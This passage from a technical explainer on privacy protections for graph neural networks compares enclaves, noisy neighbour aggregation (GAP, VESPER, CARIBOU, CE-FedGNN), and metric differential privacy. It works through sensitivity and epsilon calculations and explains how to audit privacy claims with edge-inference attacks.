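| Computer | 75.5 | 56.6 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Photo | 83.7 | 68.3 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| CoraFull | 59.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 58.0 |

With embeddings from every layer, the protected model lost at most 1.9 percentage points of accuracy and was more accurate than the unprotected model on three datasets. The design that uses only the last layer is faster, but it still took 52% to 131% longer than an unprotected model on the same processor. The paper's headline accuracy loss of under 2% is therefore for a different design than this time overhead.

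The enclave used at most 41.6 MB, but the largest network had fewer than 20,000 nodes. For a million accounts, embeddings of 128 numbers each would take 512 MB, and the computer would have to keep moving encrypted data in and out of the enclave.

Ding and colleagues then tried to infer edges from the embeddings outside the enclave. With cosine similarity, the AUC fell from 0.972 for the unprotected model to 0.765 on Cora, and from 0.987 to 0.807 on Citeseer. A model that used only the node features had AUCs of 0.754 on Cora and 0.790 on Citeseer. The remaining leakage is therefore mostly due to homophily, which an enclave can't remove. The outer network never uses the real edges, so its embeddings can't reveal much more about them than the public features and labels do.

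The paper assumes that node features are public, so GNNVault would not protect customers' deposits. It also excludes side channels, such as the timing of the computation or which parts of memory it uses. Finally, it assumes a passive attacker. Someone who controls the device could instead change one node's embedding before it enters the enclave and see which other nodes' predicted classes change, as in the *LinkTeller* attack. Releasing only the class makes this harder because small changes to the embedding often won't alter any classes, but the attacker could make large changes.

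### Which protection fits which observer

A system may need several of these methods because each protects against only some observers. The last column shows what an observer can still learn when the protection works as intended.

| Observer and message | Protection | What the observer still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on the network | Encrypted connections | Size and timing of messages |
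| Server that adds neighbour sums | Homomorphic encryption | Which clients send data, and how much |
| Client that decrypts neighbour sums | Minimum group size, overlap test, one-hop sums | The sums themselves |
| Client that receives boundary embeddings | Sums instead of single embeddings, one exchange | Whatever the shared sums reveal |
| Server that averages weight gradients | Secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption | The total with secure aggregation; only message sizes and timing with encryption |
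| Client that receives the averaged model | Many clients that don't collude | The average update |
| Client that trains a neighbour generator | Representative vectors of large clusters, or no generator | What typical neighbours look like |
| Label holder that receives an embedding for each node | Narrower embeddings, or secret sharing so that it never reads them | With narrower embeddings, which nodes are similar |
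| Company that receives cut-layer gradients | Changed labels, at a high cost in accuracy | Some of the label groups |
| Cloud companies that train the whole model | Secret sharing among servers that don't collude | Size of the graph and length of the padded lists |
| Owner of the device that runs the model | Enclave for the edges | Node features and predicted classes |
| Anyone who queries the finished model | Noise, which the next section covers; hiding the computation doesn't help | The predictions, with less certainty about any one person |

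## Adding noise and testing whether it is enough

Unlike encryption, random noise limits what even the intended reader of a message can learn, and $\varepsilon$ quantifies that limit. This number is reliable only if it is calculated correctly, so an assessor should know how to calculate it and how to test the result.

### Noisy neighbour sums

LapGraph adds noise to the table of edges. Noisy aggregation leaves the edges alone and adds noise to the sums that the model computes from them. The owner of the graph

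1. scales each node's vector to length 1;
2. adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours;
3. adds a separate random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every entry of every sum;
4. repeats these steps for the next layer, starting from the noisy sums.

The right amount of noise depends on how much one edge can change the sums. Suppose that $u$ has the vector (0.6, 0.8), $v$ has the vector (1, 0), and the two are linked. Without this edge, $u$'s sum loses (1, 0), $v$'s sum loses (0.6, 0.8), and no other sum changes. Both lost vectors have length 1 because of the first step, so the total change is

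$$\Delta=\sqrt{1^2+1^2}=\sqrt2 .$$

This number is called the sensitivity. Without the scaling, a customer with enormous deposits could change a partner's sum by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would be enough.

In an ordinary network, the effect of an edge spreads to more nodes with every layer. Here, the second layer starts from noisy sums that the accounting already treats as public. Given those sums, one edge again changes only two rows, so each aggregation adds the same cost. For $N$ aggregations,

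$$\rho=\frac{N\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

This $\rho$ is unrelated to the homophily in the label attack. With two aggregations and $\sigma=4$, $\rho$ is $2\cdot2/32=0.125$, and $\varepsilon$ is about 2.5 at $\delta=0.00001$. Each time the parties repeat the exchange with new noise, the $\rho$ of that exchange is added to the total.

| Exchanges | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ | Edges the strongest attacker detects |
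|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 8.8 | 6.6% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 36 | 97% |

The last column assumes a false positive rate of 0.1%. The strongest attacker knows every vector and every edge except one, and only has to decide whether that edge exists. Real attackers usually know much less, but after 100 exchanges the noise would no longer protect anyone from a well-informed attacker. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 2.5 over 100 exchanges would require $\sigma=40$.

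Even $\sigma=4$ is a lot of noise for someone with few relationships. With embeddings of 16 numbers, the noise added to each sum has a length of about $4\sqrt{16}=16$. That is small compared with a sum over 200 similar neighbours, which can have a length of nearly 200, but much larger than a sum over two neighbours, which has a length of at most 2. With Cora's 1,433 raw features, the noise would have a length of about 151.

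### Adding the noise only once

*GAP* (Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2022) builds a model around this method. An encoder first learns to compress the node features without using the edges. The system then computes the noisy sums once, stores them, and trains a classifier on the stored values. With $K$ layers and $T$ training steps, privacy loss therefore accumulates over $K$ aggregations instead of $KT$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the compression raised accuracy on a Facebook network by about 20 percentage points.

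Predictions for nodes in the same graph use the stored sums, so they don't add to the privacy loss. If users can submit altered features and have the system aggregate them again, as in the *LinkTeller* attack, each new aggregation increases the loss.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The comparison method randomly changes entries of the adjacency matrix and trains GraphSAGE on the result.

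| Method | Facebook | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP without noise | 80.0 | 99.4 | 91.2 |
| GAP, $\varepsilon=4$ | 76.3 | 98.7 | 83.8 |
| Changed edges, $\varepsilon=4$ | 50.4 | 84.6 | 68.3 |
| No edges at all | 50.8 | 82.4 | 71.1 |

Changing the edges was hardly better than ignoring them, and on Amazon it was worse. This may be because it adds so many false edges. Simple randomised response at $\varepsilon=4$ flips each entry with a probability of 1.8%, which by a rough calculation would add about 66,000 false edges to Cora's 5,300 or so real ones. In their 2024 study of the similarity attack, Wu and colleagues also found that noisy aggregation balanced accuracy and resistance to that attack better than flipping edges did.

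GAP lost the least accuracy on Reddit, where a typical node has 209 neighbours, and the most on Amazon, where it has 22. This fits the comparison of noise with the length of the sums.

GAP's formula is for a directed edge, which changes only one row, so its sensitivity is 1 instead of $\sqrt2$. If the system stores a mutual friendship as two directed edges, the $\rho$ for the whole friendship is twice the stated value, and a reported $\varepsilon$ of 4 becomes about 5.8 at $\delta=0.00001$.

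GAP is also difficult to use in the vertical arrangement because its encoder needs labels, which only the server has. The graph owner and the server would first have to train the encoder together without the edges. Their messages in that stage could reveal node features, which the edge-level guarantee doesn't cover.

### Noise in every training batch

*Privacy-preserving design of graph neural networks with applications to vertical federated learning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts noisy aggregation to ordinary joint training. In its system, VESPER, one company holds the graph and the features and another holds the labels. The first company adds noise at every layer and sends the embeddings from all layers to the second, which returns gradients. The model's weights can magnify the effect of an edge, so the sensitivity becomes $\sqrt2\,\|W\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the most that the weight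 matrix stretches any vector. VESPER keeps $\|W\|$ at 1.

New noise for each batch would be expensive over a long training run, so VESPER's accounting takes credit for random sampling: a batch that an edge doesn't affect reveals nothing about it. Let $n$ be the number of training nodes, $B$ the batch size, $D$ the maximum number of sampled neighbours and $L$ the number of layers. The accounting puts the probability that an edge affects a batch at

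$$\gamma=1-\binom{n-m}{B}\Big/\binom{n}{B},\qquad m=\frac{2(D^L-1)}{D-1}.$$

With 100,000 nodes, batches of 1,000 and ten sampled neighbours, $\gamma$ is about 20% for two layers and 89% for three, so the credit nearly disappears in deeper networks.

More seriously, the credit depends on the attacker not knowing which nodes are in the batch, and the label holder does know, because it has to match each embedding with a label. Guo and colleagues do not claim this credit for their own system because the observer there can also see which nodes each round updates. Only the random choice of neighbours remains hidden from VESPER's label holder, so the reported values of $\varepsilon$ are probably too low for that attacker.

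The next table shows the results at a reported $\varepsilon$ of 4, subject to the reservation above. The Finance network comes from a large online payment system, and the task is to identify risky users.

| Method | Products, accuracy | Reddit, accuracy | Finance, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 61.1% | 71.1% | 0.713 |
| Kipf–Welling, no noise | 78.3% | 94.6% | 0.801 |
| VESPER with sums | 71.3% | 82.3% | 0.670 |
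| VESPER with Kipf–Welling averages | 67.6% | 89.9% | 0.736 |
| GAP | 59.2% | 76.8% | 0.520 |

Many users in the Finance network have fewer than five links. On this network, VESPER with sums did worse than a model without edges, and its AUC reached only 0.686 even at $\varepsilon=32$. VESPER with averages kept about a quarter of the improvement that edges bring without noise.

Averages do better because VESPER uses them only for nodes with at least $D_{\min}$ neighbours, where one neighbour changes the average less. If all nodes had at least ten neighbours, the sensitivity would be about 0.2 instead of 1.4, so a seventh of the noise would be enough. Nodes with fewer than $D_{\min}$ neighbours get an embedding from their own features alone. If $D_{\min}$ is ten, a node with exactly ten neighbours switches to this method when it loses an edge, and its embedding may then change by much more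 than 0.2. The 0.2 figure doesn't account for this switch, so an assessor should check that there is enough noise to cover it.

GAP's scores here are far below those in its own paper, but the tests differ. Even the model without edges scored 82.4% on Reddit in one paper and 71.1% in the other. The 2023 paper also criticises GAP's privacy analysis for not handling sampling properly. This criticism can't apply to GAP's own edge-level experiments, which aggregated over the full graph and trained on full batches.

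### When extra layers cost almost nothing

In both methods, the cost grows in proportion to the number of layers. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Convergent Privacy Framework with Contractive GNN Layers for Multi-hop Aggregations*, showed that it can level off instead. Their layer is contractive: it brings any two sets of embeddings closer together by at least a factor $c<1$. It multiplies a mixture of the neighbours' vectors and the average over all nodes by $c$, then adds the node's original vector. Any difference that an edge makes in an early layer therefore shrinks in each later one, while every layer adds new noise. For $K$ layers,

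$$\rho=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\min\left\{K,\ \frac{1-c^K}{1+c^K}\cdot\frac{1+c}{1-c}\right\}.$$

With $c=0.5$, the second expression never exceeds 3, however deep the network is. For ten layers with $\Delta=\sqrt2$ and $\sigma=4$, $\varepsilon$ falls from 6.0 to 3.1. With $c=0.9$, the privacy bound for ten layers is about the same as for 9.2 ordinary ones, so there is little to gain.

The proof assumes that the attacker sees only the final embeddings. It therefore does not apply to VESPER, which sends the embeddings from every layer, or to collaborative inference, in which clients exchange embeddings before each layer. In those systems the privacy losses of the layers still add up. Repeating the whole computation with new noise also adds to the privacy loss, whatever the value of $c$.

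Zheng and Li call their system CARIBOU. The table gives its accuracy in percent. In the last dataset, nodes form chains of eight, and only the first node of each chain has useful features.

| Dataset | No edges | CARIBOU, $\varepsilon=1$ | CARIBOU, $\varepsilon=8$ | GAP, $\varepsilon=8$ | CARIBOU, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 72.9 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 79.0 | 89.3 |
| PubMed | 84.9 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 89.9 |
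| Computers | 83.9 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 90.1 | 92.4 |
| Photo | 91.1 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Facebook | 51.1 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Chains of eight | 40.6 | 84.4 | 93.8 | 65.6 | 100 |

These scores are the best of three runs, so they overstate what a typical run would achieve. The overstatement may be large for the chains, where every score is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests a test set of about 32 nodes. The table leaves out GAP's scores at $\varepsilon=1$ because one of the paper's rows is probably a copying error: the scores at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=4$ are identical on all nine datasets, while those at $\varepsilon=2$ are mostly higher.

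### Hiding a person instead of an edge

Removing a person from the graph removes their vector from the sums of all their neighbours. If everyone has at most $D$ neighbours, up to $D$ sums each change by a vector of length 1, so the sensitivity is $\sqrt D$. For $D=100$, two aggregations and $\sigma=4$, $\varepsilon$ rises to about 23. Bringing $\varepsilon$ back to 2.5 requires $\sigma=28$. In 16 dimensions, the noise is then about 113 long, while a sum over 100 neighbours has a length of at most 100.

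GAP bounds $D$ by sampling each person's neighbours. It also has to train the encoder and the classifier with noise, because both use features and labels that belong to the hidden person. At a node-level $\varepsilon$ of 8, GAP's accuracy was 63.2% on Facebook, 94.0% on Reddit and 77.4% on Amazon. A model with the same protection but no edges scored 50.2%, 81.5% and 73.6%, so using the edges still improved accuracy, though not by much on Amazon.

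This calculation counts only other people's sums. In GAP, the hidden person's own sum goes only to the classifier, which trains with noise. A server that receives one sum per customer also receives the hidden person's sum. That sum can have a length of up to 100, so covering it would take about ten times as much noise again. If the customer were removed, their row would also be missing, and no amount of noise in the remaining rows would hide that.

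Some systems have no trusted party to add up the vectors. For example, phones or radios that exchange signals directly with their neighbours would each have to add noise to their own vector before sending it, which is called local noise. A unit vector can change by a length of up to 2, when it reverses direction, so one message with $\sigma=4$ again has an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.5. But the sum now includes noise from every vector. With 16 numbers per vector, the total noise over $m$ neighbours has a length of about $16\sqrt m$, compared with 16 when one party adds noise to the finished sum. The neighbours' signal can therefore match the noise only with at least 256 neighbours, instead of 16.

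Local noise protects features, but the receiver still knows who sent each message, so the edge is visible. Sajadmanesh and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind, in which features and labels are private but a central server knows the edges. Repetition weakens local noise too. If a device sends the same vector 100 times with new noise each time, its neighbour can average the copies and reduce the noise to a tenth. A device whose features don't change should therefore draw the noise once and reuse the noisy vector.

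### A guarantee that depends on distance

CE-FedGNN, the system by Guo and colleagues, sends a separate embedding for each boundary account, so it faces the same problem as local noise. Its solution is to promise less. Metric differential privacy requires that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ at distance $d(x,x')$,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\delta .$$

Similar inputs are hard to tell apart, but the privacy guarantee weakens as the inputs become more different. CE-FedGNN measures this difference as the distance between embeddings. If it shares an account's embedding $R$ times with noise of scale $\sigma$, the privacy loss relative to another embedding at distance $r$ is $\rho=Rr^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

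For example, take $R=100$, $\sigma=1$ and embeddings of length 1. For two embeddings at the maximum distance of 2, $\rho$ is 200 and $\varepsilon$ is nearly 300, which is effectively no protection. At a distance of 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is about 5.3. The noise is the same in both cases, and $\varepsilon$ is smaller in the second only because the two embeddings are closer together and so easier to make indistinguishable.

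Guo and colleagues measure the distance from each account's embedding to its 50th nearest neighbour and set $r$ to the 90th percentile of these distances. This guarantees that, for at least 90% of accounts, an observer will find it hard to tell the account's embedding from those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

The observer may still learn what those 50 accounts have in common. If they all belong to people with large cash deposits, the embedding reveals that. The remaining 10% of accounts are the most isolated, so unusual customers, who may need protection most, get a weaker guarantee. The guarantee also covers only one account's embedding at a time. A customer with 100 partners influences up to 100 other embeddings, which an observer can combine.

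This guarantee does not cover model parameters or gradient estimates. Guo and colleagues add a little noise to them ($\sigma=0.001$ in the experiments), but their formula adds it after averaging, so a curious server would see each client's exact update and could try the gradient attacks from earlier sections.

On a synthetic bank network of about 515,000 accounts, CE-FedGNN had an F1 score of 0.66. The best competing method scored 0.57, and clients that shared only model parameters scored 0.54. On the largest network with few illicit payments, the corresponding scores were 0.32, 0.13 and 0. Guo and colleagues don't state the noise level for these results, so the scores don't show how accurate the system is at a given $\varepsilon$. In separate tests on two of the networks, moderate noise had little effect, but stronger noise clearly reduced performance. They stress that the system stayed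 competitive with sharing only parameters even under fairly strong noise. But a bank could conclude that sharing embeddings at that noise level may no longer be worth the risk.

Matching those tests to a value of $\varepsilon$ requires care because the privacy theorem assumes embeddings of length 1, while the noise experiments allow lengths up to 5. If the vectors are five times as long and the noise stays the same, the distances between them are five times as large and $\rho$ is 25 times as large.

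### When a weak guarantee still stops an attack

Wu and colleagues tested noisy aggregation against the attack that looks for similar embeddings. They first proved a limit for any attack on a single edge, even by someone who has the model's weights and the embeddings from every layer. For sums, averages and Kipf and Welling's network,

$$\text{false positive rate}+\text{miss rate}\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{1-\exp\left(-\sum_l\|W_l\|^2/\sigma^2\right)} .$$

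Random guessing has a total error of 1. With two layers, $\|W_l\|=1$ and $\sigma=4$, the bound is 0.66, so no attack can do much better than guessing. The bound falls to 0.07 at $\sigma=1$ and is practically zero at $\sigma=0.1$. It is weaker for graph attention networks, where the exponent is four times as large.

Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks in two ways. In the first, they kept $\|W_l\|$ close to 1 and used noise between 0.01 and 1. As expected, greater privacy came with lower accuracy. Wider embeddings made both the attack less successful and the model less accurate, because each extra dimension added noise while the total signal stayed about the same.

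In the second, they let the weights grow freely and used noise of 1, 2 or 4. On Cora, with embeddings of more than 1,024 numbers, the attack's AUC fell below 0.6 while the model's accuracy stayed above 70%. The attack failed, but the formal guarantee still allowed almost perfect detection of edges, because the weights had grown so much that the theoretical bound was practically zero.

The attack's failure is weak evidence of what a better attacker could do with the same embeddings. A model that classifies 70% of papers correctly gives the label holder a good idea of each paper's class, and linked papers often share a class. If the model's mistakes were random and Cora's seven classes were equally large, guessing that every pair with the same predicted class is linked would have an AUC of about 0.64. This rule would beat the similarity attack, and an attacker with the true labels would do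 even better. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the similarity attack has limits as a tool for auditing privacy.

### Testing a claimed value of $\varepsilon$

An attack can disprove a privacy claim, and the definition of differential privacy shows how. Let $G$ be a graph with a chosen edge and $G'$ the same graph without it. Let $S$ be the set of all outputs that lead the attacker to answer "the edge exists". The attacker's true positive rate, TPR, is the probability of $S$ when the system runs on $G$. The false positive rate, FPR, is the probability of $S$ when it runs on $G'$. Putting these into the definition gives

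$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}} .$$

Suppose an assessor runs the system 1,000 times with the edge and 1,000 times without it, and the attacker answers "yes" in 600 of the runs with the edge and 20 of the runs without it. The estimate of $\varepsilon$ is $\ln(0.60/0.02)=3.4$. Allowing for chance, the TPR could be as low as 0.57 and the FPR as high as 0.031, which would lower the estimate to 2.9. A claim of $\varepsilon=2.5$ would therefore be false, because of either a mistake in the accounting or a bug in the software.

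A bound below the claimed $\varepsilon$ proves much less. For the single noisy exchange with $\varepsilon=2.5$, even the strongest attacker detects only 12.6% of edges at a false positive rate of 5%, and the bound is 0.9. A weaker attacker would get a lower bound. The number of runs also limits the bound. With no false positives in 1,000 runs, the false positive rate could still be about 0.003, so the test can't show an $\varepsilon$ above 5.8. Disproving a claim of $\varepsilon=8$ would take about 9,000 runs on each side even for a perfect attack, and disproving $\varepsilon=16$ would take about 27 million.

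**Why one graph is not enough.** Most of the attacks in earlier sections had to separate linked pairs from unlinked pairs in a single graph, and the audit formula doesn't apply to their TPRs and FPRs. In the earlier Cora example, guessing that every same-class pair is linked gives a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of about 0.14. From these rates, the formula would wrongly give a lower bound of 1.7 on $\varepsilon$, even for a system that sends no messages. Running the system with and without the same edge removes this effect of homophily, because everything else about the two people stays the same.

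**An attacker who knows about the noise.** Zheng and Li tested CARIBOU with the *LinkTeller* attack, whose AUC was 0.86 to 0.998 without noise and 0.36 to 0.48 with it. But the scores were about the same at $\varepsilon=32$ as at $\varepsilon=1$, which suggests that the noise disabled this particular attack and that the scores are weak evidence of how much protection a given $\varepsilon$ provides. *LinkTeller* divides the effect of a tiny change by its size, which mostly magnifies the noise if the system draws new noise for each answer. An attacker who knew that would make large changes and average many answers. Reversing the attack's rankings on Computers, where its AUC was lowest, would also raise the AUC from 0.36 to 0.64.

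A better attack on noisy sums follows from the method itself. Let $s_u$ be the noisy sum for $u$, $k_u$ the sum of the vectors of $u$'s other neighbours, and $x_u$ the vector of $u$, and define the same for $v$. The attacker computes

$$T=\sum_{\text{aggregations}}\big[(s_u-k_u)\cdot x_v+(s_v-k_v)\cdot x_u\big].$$

Each of the two products averages 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker answers "yes" when $T$ is above a threshold, which the assessor should choose on one set of runs and test on another. In practice the attacker may not know $k_u$, but an assessor auditing a guarantee should provide it, because the guarantee is supposed to hold even against an attacker who knows $k_u$. This version needs only the messages, not a fully trained model, so thousands of runs are practical.

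Sajadmanesh and colleagues tested the node-level claim with an attack that guesses from the model's confidence whether a person was in the training data. On Facebook, the attack's AUC fell from 0.82 without noise to 0.53 at $\varepsilon=16$. At that value, the guarantee allows probabilities to differ by a factor of almost nine million, so it can hardly explain the result. The test is useful evidence that noise weakens this attack, but the attack uses only predictions, and a server that receives embeddings has much more information.

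Noisy sums give every edge the same guarantee, but someone with two partners loses nearly all the benefit of the graph, while someone with 200 loses little. Average accuracy hides this difference. Real attacks may also come closer to the theoretical limit for people with few partners, because the attacker has fewer other vectors to know and subtract. As with reconstruction errors, an assessor should report accuracy and attack results by number of partners, and an audit should include edges of people with few partners.

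The audit has to give the attacker all the messages from a full training run, because testing one round doesn't test a privacy claim about 100 rounds. The privacy accounting should cover the same messages, including those from failed runs and runs used only to choose settings. A server that took part in 20 trial runs has received 20 sets of embeddings, even if the company keeps only the last model. Training again after the graph changes adds to the privacy loss for old relationships that remain in it.

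The two ends of a cross-client edge may send their sums to different receivers. Each receiver then sees one changed row, so the sensitivity is 1. If the receivers combine what they see, the sensitivity is $\sqrt2$ again and $\rho$ doubles. The calculation of $\varepsilon$ should therefore account for collusion, as should the list of who sees what.
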